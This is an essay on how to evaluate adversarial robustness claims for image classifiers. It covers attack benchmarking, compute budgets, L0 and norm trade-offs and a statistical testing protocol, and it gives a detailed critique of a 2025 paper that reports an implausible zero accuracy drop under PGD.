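An L2 penalty is less likely than most defences to cause gradient masking, because it adds nothing to the finished network, which remains an ordinary differentiable function that AutoAttack can attack in full. There is more reason to run an adaptive attack when training penalises something the attacker relies on, such as the input gradient or the logits, or when the warning signs of masking appear.

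### Bugs and unequal compute

Two attacks with the same name can give very different results. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. AttackBench gave every attack the same budget of forward and backward passes and kept the best perturbation each one found, even if it wasn't the last.

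AttackBench scores an attack over a range of ε. It plots the model's accuracy under that attack at each ε, along with the lowest accuracy that any attack reached. The smaller the area between the two curves, the higher the attack's "optimality", up to 100%. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A paper that names APGD but not the code and settings could have used either the stronger or the weaker implementation.

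Comparing PGD with AutoAttack also mixes the effect of the attack's design with the effect of the amount of computation. If no attack succeeds early, AutoAttack's three gradient-based parts take 1,900 steps per image (100 with cross-entropy, and 900 each for targeted APGD and FAB), while PGD-20 takes 20. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* gives times for attacks on Wide ResNets at 8/255, with 100 steps per run, which help separate the two effects.

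| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.3% | 272 s | 44.1% | 213 s |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 68.2% | 276 s | 39.6% | 216 s |
| Their improved untargeted attack | 67.4% | 275 s | 38.9% | 215 s |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.3% | 1,938 s | 38.8% | 1,241 s |

The targeted attack lowers accuracy further than cross-entropy does, by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 on CIFAR-100, but takes six or seven times as long. Switching to the DLR loss takes no longer than cross-entropy and gives 2.1 and 4.5 of those points. The improved version, which takes a few preparatory steps before using the DLR loss, gives nearly all of them. So most of cross-entropy's shortfall comes from the loss, and a tester with little computing time should change the loss before adding steps. The shortfall is larger on CIFAR-100, so a gain measured with cross-entropy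 alone is more suspect there.

### Beyond the trained budget

Robustness at one perturbation budget is weak evidence of robustness at a larger one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST either with no attack, with PGD at ε = 0.1 or with PGD at ε = 0.2 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), and tested it using 20-step PGD with three restarts.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
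|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Under attack, the network adversarially trained at ε = 0.2 is more accurate than the other adversarially trained network by 2.3 points at ε = 0.1 and by 60 points at ε = 0.2, but its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower. A regulariser that adds two points at the trained budget may therefore help no more than training with a slightly larger budget.

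Durgule also recorded every step of the attack to see whether its path indicates how robust a network is. The average loss at the last step was 0.388 for one adversarially trained network and 0.440 for the other, and Durgule concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness. But the 60-point difference between these networks is at ε = 0.2, while the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two are almost equally robust and one would expect similar curves.

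The gradient measurements support the paper's point better. At the first step of the attack, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. A value near 1 means the gradient keeps its direction. The network with the less stable gradients was slightly more robust at the same ε, although people often take stable gradients as a sign of a well-behaved network. These results come from one small architecture, and Durgule did not run AutoAttack.

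An attack used to test a range of ε needs to be able to move pixels further as ε grows. Galloway and colleagues reported that their small network with weight decay overtook Mądry and colleagues' much larger one above 40/255. But their PGD took 20 steps of 2/255, so no pixel could move more than 40/255 from its random start. Above ε = 20/255, some pixels could no longer reach the far edge of their allowed range. As ε grew, the perturbation also contained more random noise and relatively less attack, so the crossover is not good evidence of robustness to large perturbations.

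### Changing a few pixels a lot

Galloway and colleagues make their strongest claim for weight decay about L0 perturbations, which change only some of the input values but can change those by any amount. They compared their four-layer network, trained with PGD and weight decay, to Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained Wide ResNet. Neither network was trained on L0 attacks.

In the first test they swapped randomly chosen pixels, treating each colour channel separately. With 26% of the pixels swapped, the small network was 63.1% accurate, the PGD-trained Wide ResNet 31.7%, and the same Wide ResNet without adversarial training 15.4%. The small network has lower clean accuracy, and it was more accurate than the PGD-trained Wide ResNet only when more than about 11% of pixels had been swapped.

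Random swapping tests resistance to noise, since it doesn't search for the most harmful swap. The second test was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to pick the pairs of values that most favour a chosen wrong class and sets them to full brightness. The table shows how often the attack made the model predict the chosen class.

| Source images | Values the attack may change | Wide ResNet | Small network with decay |
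|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 33% | 20% |
| 10 | 3% | 81% | 69% |
| 10 | 5% | 89% | 88% |
| 100 | 1% | 28.4% | 26.9% |

The small network looks 13 points harder to fool at the 1% limit with ten images, but only 1.5 points harder with a hundred, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The large advantage under random swaps nearly disappears when an attacker chooses the pixels.

The 31-point difference between the two architectures in the swap test doesn't show how much weight decay contributes either, because the networks differ in other ways that could affect how they respond to scrambled pixels. The small network has four layers and about 185,000 weights, while the Wide ResNet has 32 layers and roughly 250 times as many weights. The small network also has no batch normalisation and used label smoothing. The relevant comparison is between two copies of the small network, one with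 decay and one without. Galloway and colleagues say that decay helped at every amount of swapping, most clearly below 20% and between 40% and 90%, but they give no figures for this in the text. Decay probably helps somewhat against this kind of noise.

### Why norms conflict

Improving robustness in one norm can reduce it in another, as a linear classifier shows. An L∞ attacker lowers the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An L0 attacker who can change k pixels, each by at most 1, lowers it by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights. Suppose two classifiers both give an image a score of 2, one with weights of 0.1 on 100 pixels and the other with weights of 1 on 5 pixels. The L∞ attacker can lower the first score by 10ε and the second by only 5ε, but an L0 attacker who changes three pixels can lower the first by at most 0.3 and the second by 3, which is enough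 to make it negative.

| Weights | Drop under L∞, ε = 0.25 | Drop under L0, up to 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 on 100 pixels | 2.5 (label changes) | 0.5 |
| 1 on 5 pixels | 1.25 | 5 (label changes) |

Each classifier fails against the attack that the other one resists. (The L0 figures assume that the attacker can move each pixel the full distance from 0 to 1 or back.)

Galloway and colleagues saw this conflict in their classifiers of handwritten 3s and 7s. Setting about 20 of an image's 784 pixels to full brightness defeated the FGSM-trained model, which had a few large weights. The undefended model resisted this attack but failed against FGSM. The model with an L2 penalty was reasonably robust to both, as expected, since the penalty discourages very large weights. An L1 penalty encourages sparse weights, so although it helps against L∞ attacks, it may make a model more vulnerable to L0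 attacks.

Evidence from deep networks is harder to interpret. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case over these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing, even when their average robustness had improved. That worst case depends heavily on the largest strengths tested, because any classifier fails if the attacker can change the input enough. Still, the result shows that average robustness over several norms can improve while an attacker who picks the best method still succeeds.

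### A protocol for testing a regulariser

A fair test compares two training recipes that differ only in the regulariser, and gives both the same tuning effort and the same attacks.

1. Tune both recipes on held-out images with the same number of trials. For the baseline, this means searching over weight decay (including none), learning rate, training length and the training ε.
2. Choose checkpoints by the same rule for both, again on held-out images. Use a short attack with a margin or DLR loss as well as PGD, to avoid favouring masked checkpoints.
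3. Train at least five pairs of networks, each pair with its own random seed.
4. Run AutoAttack, PGD with large steps and restarts, and attacks transferred from suitable surrogates. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack, and also publish each attack's separate score. If the attacks disagree sharply, design an adaptive one.
5. Repeat this at several values of ε, from zero until accuracy reaches chance, and scale the step size with ε. Count an adversarial example found at one ε at every larger ε too.
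6. Test L2 and L0 attacks too, and report them separately from the norm used in training.
7. Give a confidence interval for the gain.

For one pair of networks, the interval should use the fact that both faced the same n images. If b images survive only on the regularised network and c only on the baseline, an approximate 95% interval for the gain is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

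With n = 10,000, b = 800 and c = 600, the gain is 2.0 points, give or take 0.7. With the same proportions on 1,000 images, it is 2.0 points, give or take 2.3, so the true gain could be zero. Many papers save time by attacking only 1,000 images, which is too few to confirm gains of this size.

This interval accounts only for the choice of test images, but results also vary between training runs. If five pairs of networks show gains of 0.5, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.5 points, the mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the standard error is 1.12/√5 = 0.5. With five pairs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4 points. With three pairs and the same mean and standard deviation, the multiplier would be 4.30 and the interval would run from −0.8 to 4.8 points.

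## What does a reported zero accuracy drop under PGD show?

*Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification* (Pham, Ho and Doan, 2025) reports that adversarial training with an L2 penalty reduced the accuracy drop under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 65.93% to 0.00%. The paper's other results make it very unlikely that the networks became robust. One network kept 87.50% accuracy under PGD but only 18.44% under FGSM at the same ε. More likely, the PGD attack didn't work.

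### The method and its settings

Pham and colleagues call the method adversarial training with weight regularisation (ATWR). They start with a network trained on unaltered images, then fine-tune it to minimise

$$L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_2\|W\|_2^2$$

where the first term is the loss on unaltered images, the second is the loss on attacked copies and W is the network's weights. A grid search on validation images gave λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.005. Fine-tuning lasted 100 to 500 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001.

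Ghiasi and colleagues add ½λ‖w‖² to a single loss. Written in that form, the ATWR penalty has λ = 0.005, more than five times their best fixed value for CIFAR-10 (0.00089). But Ghiasi and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times as high, so under plain gradient descent ATWR would shrink the weights more slowly per step. Pham and colleagues don't name their optimiser or batch size, so it is hard to judge how strong the penalty was in practice.

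They applied ATWR to six architectures on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which makes 18 networks. FGSM, BIM and PGD all used ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5/255, which is about three times the usual ε for CIFAR-10. PGD and BIM took steps of 2/255 (2/299 for Inception v3). The settings list 100 "epochs" for PGD, presumably meaning steps, and no number of steps for BIM.

### The C&W attack

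The fourth attack, C&W, comes from Carlini and Wagner. It looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. An untargeted L2 version minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\max\big(0,\;z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i\big)$$

where z are the logits of the altered image and y is the correct class. The second term measures how far the correct logit leads, and becomes zero once another class catches up. The constant c sets how much that lead matters compared with the size of the change.

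Suppose the correct logit leads by 2, and moving the image a distance r in the best direction reduces the lead by 4r, so the attacker reaches the boundary at r = 0.5. With c = 0.1, the objective is r² + 0.1(2 − 4r). This is smallest at r = 0.2, where the correct class still leads by 1.2, so the attack fails. With any c above 0.25, the minimum is at the boundary. Attackers therefore usually try several values of c, but Pham and colleagues list c = 1.0 and one search step, which suggests that they tried only one.

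In this form, C&W sets no limit ε on the size of the change, so a successful attack proves little about robustness at ε = 0.1 unless the tester also reports that size. Pham and colleagues don't report it for the defended networks. If another attack has already found an adversarial example for an image, C&W's failure on that image is uninformative, because C&W could have found the same example.

### FGSM limits the possible robust accuracy

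These are the results for ResNet50, a 50-layer ResNet, on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with ATWR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.13% | 87.81% |
| FGSM | 61.25% | 18.44% |
| PGD | 43.75% | 87.50% |
| BIM | 47.82% | 0.00% |
| C&W | 84.11% | 0.00% |

FGSM changes each pixel value by at most 0.1, so every image it produces is also within the limit set for PGD. If both attacks were run on the same network, its robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 is at most 18.44%, and PGD missed an adversarial example for at least 69% of the test images. The network with ATWR also did worse than the undefended one under three of the four attacks.

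Pham and colleagues don't state that they tested a single network with all four attacks, but for each of the 18 networks they report the same clean accuracy beside every attack. Four separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree that closely every time. If they had trained a separate network against each attack and tested it with that attack, ATWR would have failed on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, BIM and C&W, and the PGD result would not be evidence of resistance to any other attack.

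The abstract also highlights C&W on MNIST, where the accuracy drop fell from 100% to 0.31%. ResNet101 and DenseNet121 both match the lower figure. FGSM reduced their accuracy to 25.00% and 34.69%, so adversarial examples existed for most images and C&W failed to find them.

A simpler attack that lowers accuracy more than PGD at the same ε is a reason to doubt the PGD score. Pham and colleagues instead attribute the mixed results under FGSM and BIM to the "simpler perturbation strategy" of these attacks. Their PGD score is also implausibly high. *Towards Fast and Robust Adversarial Training for Image Classification* (Chen, 2020), which they cite, reports 46.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 48.05% when combined with TRADES.

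### Why PGD may have failed

The PGD attack seems to have been weak even against undefended networks. An undefended ResNet50 kept 76.56% accuracy on ImageNet under the attack, although Doldo and colleagues needed a median of only three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet classifier at 4/255. On MNIST, an undefended AlexNet (an early image classifier) kept only 64.06% accuracy under FGSM but 100% under PGD, so by the paper's main measure it was already perfectly robust to PGD.

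One possible cause is a formula in the paper. Pham and colleagues first describe PGD correctly, as many steps with a projection. Where they explain how to make training examples, however, they print

$$x'=x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

With α = 2/255, this is a single FGSM step of about a thirteenth of the stated perturbation budget. If the test code did the same, the attack used only that fraction of the budget.

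The reported image quality fits this. Pham and colleagues measure the similarity between original and attacked images by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which for pixel values from 0 to 1 is −20 log₁₀ of the root-mean-square change. Changing every value by 0.1 gives 20 decibels, and changing every value by 2/255 gives 42. They report that PGD images made on undefended networks average over 30 decibels, equivalent to a typical change below 0.032. A 100-step attack would normally change many pixels by the maximum allowed, giving a ratio closer to 20 decibels.

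An attack that takes only a single small step would explain a small drop in accuracy better than a drop of exactly zero. Including the two other defences they propose, Pham and colleagues report results for 54 defended networks. Of the 35 that scored above chance, 32 had exactly the same accuracy with and without PGD. Even a weak attack should make the networks misclassify a few more borderline images, particularly on CIFAR-100, where the ATWR networks already got about a third or more of the unaltered images wrong. A bug that passed the original images to the defended networks would produce this pattern, but it is only a guess that there was one.

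Vanishing gradients are a less likely cause. FGSM uses the gradient at the original image, and it made ResNet50 misclassify most CIFAR-10 images, so the gradient there was useful.

The BIM results are also questionable, because the paper's main formula for BIM clips the altered image only to the valid range from 0 to 1. With steps of 2/255, the change to a pixel can exceed the ε of 0.1 after 13 steps and reach 200/255 after 100. If the code followed this formula, the 0.00% under BIM may come from changes far larger than the budget, and would not count against ATWR at ε = 0.1. Another formula in the paper, again for training examples, does clip to ε. With that clipping, BIM and PGD would differ only in the random start and perhaps the number of steps, which can't plausibly explain scores of 0.00% and 87.50%. So at least one of the two attacks probably didn't run as described. The limit of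 18.44% from FGSM holds either way.

### A zero drop at 12.5% accuracy

| Architecture with ATWR, CIFAR-10 | Clean | FGSM | PGD | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 87.81% | 18.44% | 87.50% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet101 | 85.31% | 16.88% | 85.31% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AlexNet | 12.50% | 12.50% | 12.50% | 12.50% | 12.50% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.62% | 15.62% | 85.62% | 3.44% | 22.50% |
| DenseNet121 | 85.62% | 18.75% | 85.62% | 4.69% | 31.25% |
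| Inception v3 | 87.19% | 16.88% | 87.19% | 2.19% | 30.00% |

AlexNet is barely better than guessing among ten classes, probably because it gives every image the same label. Its accuracy drop is zero under every attack, which makes it the most robust network here by that measure.

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that AlexNet failed, and suggest that the penalty constrains shallow networks too much. The lack of batch normalisation may matter more than depth. The standard AlexNet has none, unlike the other five architectures, so a heavy penalty shrinks its logits.

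The way they calculate the drop hides this failure. They define it as the undefended network's accuracy (the "Acc-origin" column) minus the accuracy under attack, but for defended networks they subtract from the defended network's own clean accuracy. The 65.93-point drop in the abstract belongs to an undefended MobileNetV2, which fell from 92.19% to 26.26%. With ATWR, it scored 85.62% both with and without PGD. By that definition, its drop would be 6.57 points instead of zero, and AlexNet's would be 76.56 points.

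### Conflicting results and small samples

Pham and colleagues also compare ATWR with other defences on ResNet50, and some of these figures contradict their main results.

| Dataset and attack | ATWR accuracy, main results | ATWR accuracy, comparison with other defences |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 87.50% | 93.13% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 0.00% | 91.50% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 66.88% | 77.19% |
| CIFAR-100, C&W | 0.00% | 70.00% |

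The 93.13% and 77.19% are exactly the undefended network's accuracies on unaltered images. Someone may have subtracted the zero drop in the main results from these accuracies, which are the wrong starting point. That wouldn't explain the C&W figures, which differ by 70 points or more. On MNIST, the comparison gives identical scores under PGD and C&W for all five defences it lists, which looks like a copying error.

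The main results also seem to come from few images. Every accuracy reported for ATWR in them is a multiple of 1/320 after rounding (87.81% is 281 out of 320). This suggests that Pham and colleagues tested each network on 320 images, although they describe test sets of 10,000. An approximate 95% margin of error for 87.8% would then be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.878\times0.122}{320}}\approx 3.6\ \text{points}$$

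compared with 0.6 points for 10,000 images. An error of this size can't explain the 69-point gap between FGSM and PGD, but it makes differences of two or three points between architectures meaningless. The 91.50% in the comparison is not a multiple of 1/320, so it must come from another set of images or another source. For undefended networks, the MNIST and ImageNet figures are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests an even smaller test.

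### No test of the penalty itself

Even if the PGD scores were right, they wouldn't show what the weight penalty adds, because Pham and colleagues don't report results for ATWR with λ₂ = 0 and everything else unchanged. Fine-tuning alone can change a network considerably. Inception v3's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, for example, rose from 78.13% before ATWR to 87.19% after it.

The nearest substitute is their comparison with standard adversarial training, which they list as unregularised. Under PGD, this baseline scored 30.00% on CIFAR-10 and 40.00% on MNIST, and the paper doesn't give its training settings. The MNIST figure is very low compared with the 95.2% that Mosbach and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored under default PGD with three times the ε. A large lead over this baseline is therefore poor evidence for the penalty.

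### The gradient and ensemble versions

Adversarial training with gradient regularisation (ATGR) replaces the weight penalty with the squared length of the loss gradient at the attacked image:

$$L_{\text{clean}}+\beta_1L_{\text{adv}}+\beta_2\|\nabla_{x'}L_{\text{adv}}(x')\|_2^2,\qquad \beta_1=\beta_2=1$$

Fifteen of the 18 ATGR networks scored at chance level, with the same accuracy on clean and attacked images. Pham and colleagues argue that ATGR helps detect attacks because it amplifies the change an attack causes in a network's output. The accuracies of these 15 networks show no such change. The networks' confidence could still differ between clean and attacked images, but the paper reports no confidence scores, detection rates or false alarms.

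Ensemble adversarial training with regularisation (EATR) trains on FGSM, PGD, BIM and C&W examples together and adds a weight or gradient penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Its results are more believable. On MNIST, all six networks kept at least 94% accuracy under every attack, which is plausible at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, ResNet50 scored 41.56% under FGSM and 21.25% under BIM, compared with 18.44% and 0.00% for ATWR. Training on several attacks probably helped, but there is no version without the penalty to show whether regularisation contributed.

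The results don't support the abstract's description of EATR as consistently robust across all attacks and models, with clean accuracy within 10% of the original. AlexNet's accuracy fell to 9.06% on CIFAR-10, and DenseNet121's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 81.56% to 15.94%. PGD again left the accuracy of all 18 networks unchanged. On MNIST, MobileNetV2 did better under FGSM (96.25%) than on clean images (95.00%). Pham and colleagues attribute this to better calibration, but robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker is allowed to leave the image unaltered.

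### Tests that would settle the matter

The journal's page for the article has no correction notice, and there appears to be no published reply. Pham and colleagues announce their source code, but the article prints one address and links to a different repository. *FGSM Attack on CNN-based image classifiers* (Doan and Pham, 2025), a related paper by two of them, proposes FGSM adversarial training with regularisation. It addresses defence against FGSM, so it doesn't resolve the question about the PGD result.

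Anyone with the trained networks could check the main claim in this order:

1. Record the largest pixel change each attack makes to each image. This would show at once whether PGD changed the images at all, and whether BIM stayed within 0.1.
2. Start PGD from the FGSM image and keep the best image found. PGD then can't do worse than FGSM, so accuracy on ResNet50 should be 18.44% or lower on the same images.
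3. Run AutoAttack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, at 8/255 for comparison with other work and at 25.5/255 for the original claim.
4. Attack the networks with examples transferred from other architectures, which Pham and colleagues leave to future work.
5. Fine-tune again with λ₂ = 0 and with several smaller values, using the same attacks and several random seeds. Only this test would measure what the weight penalty adds.
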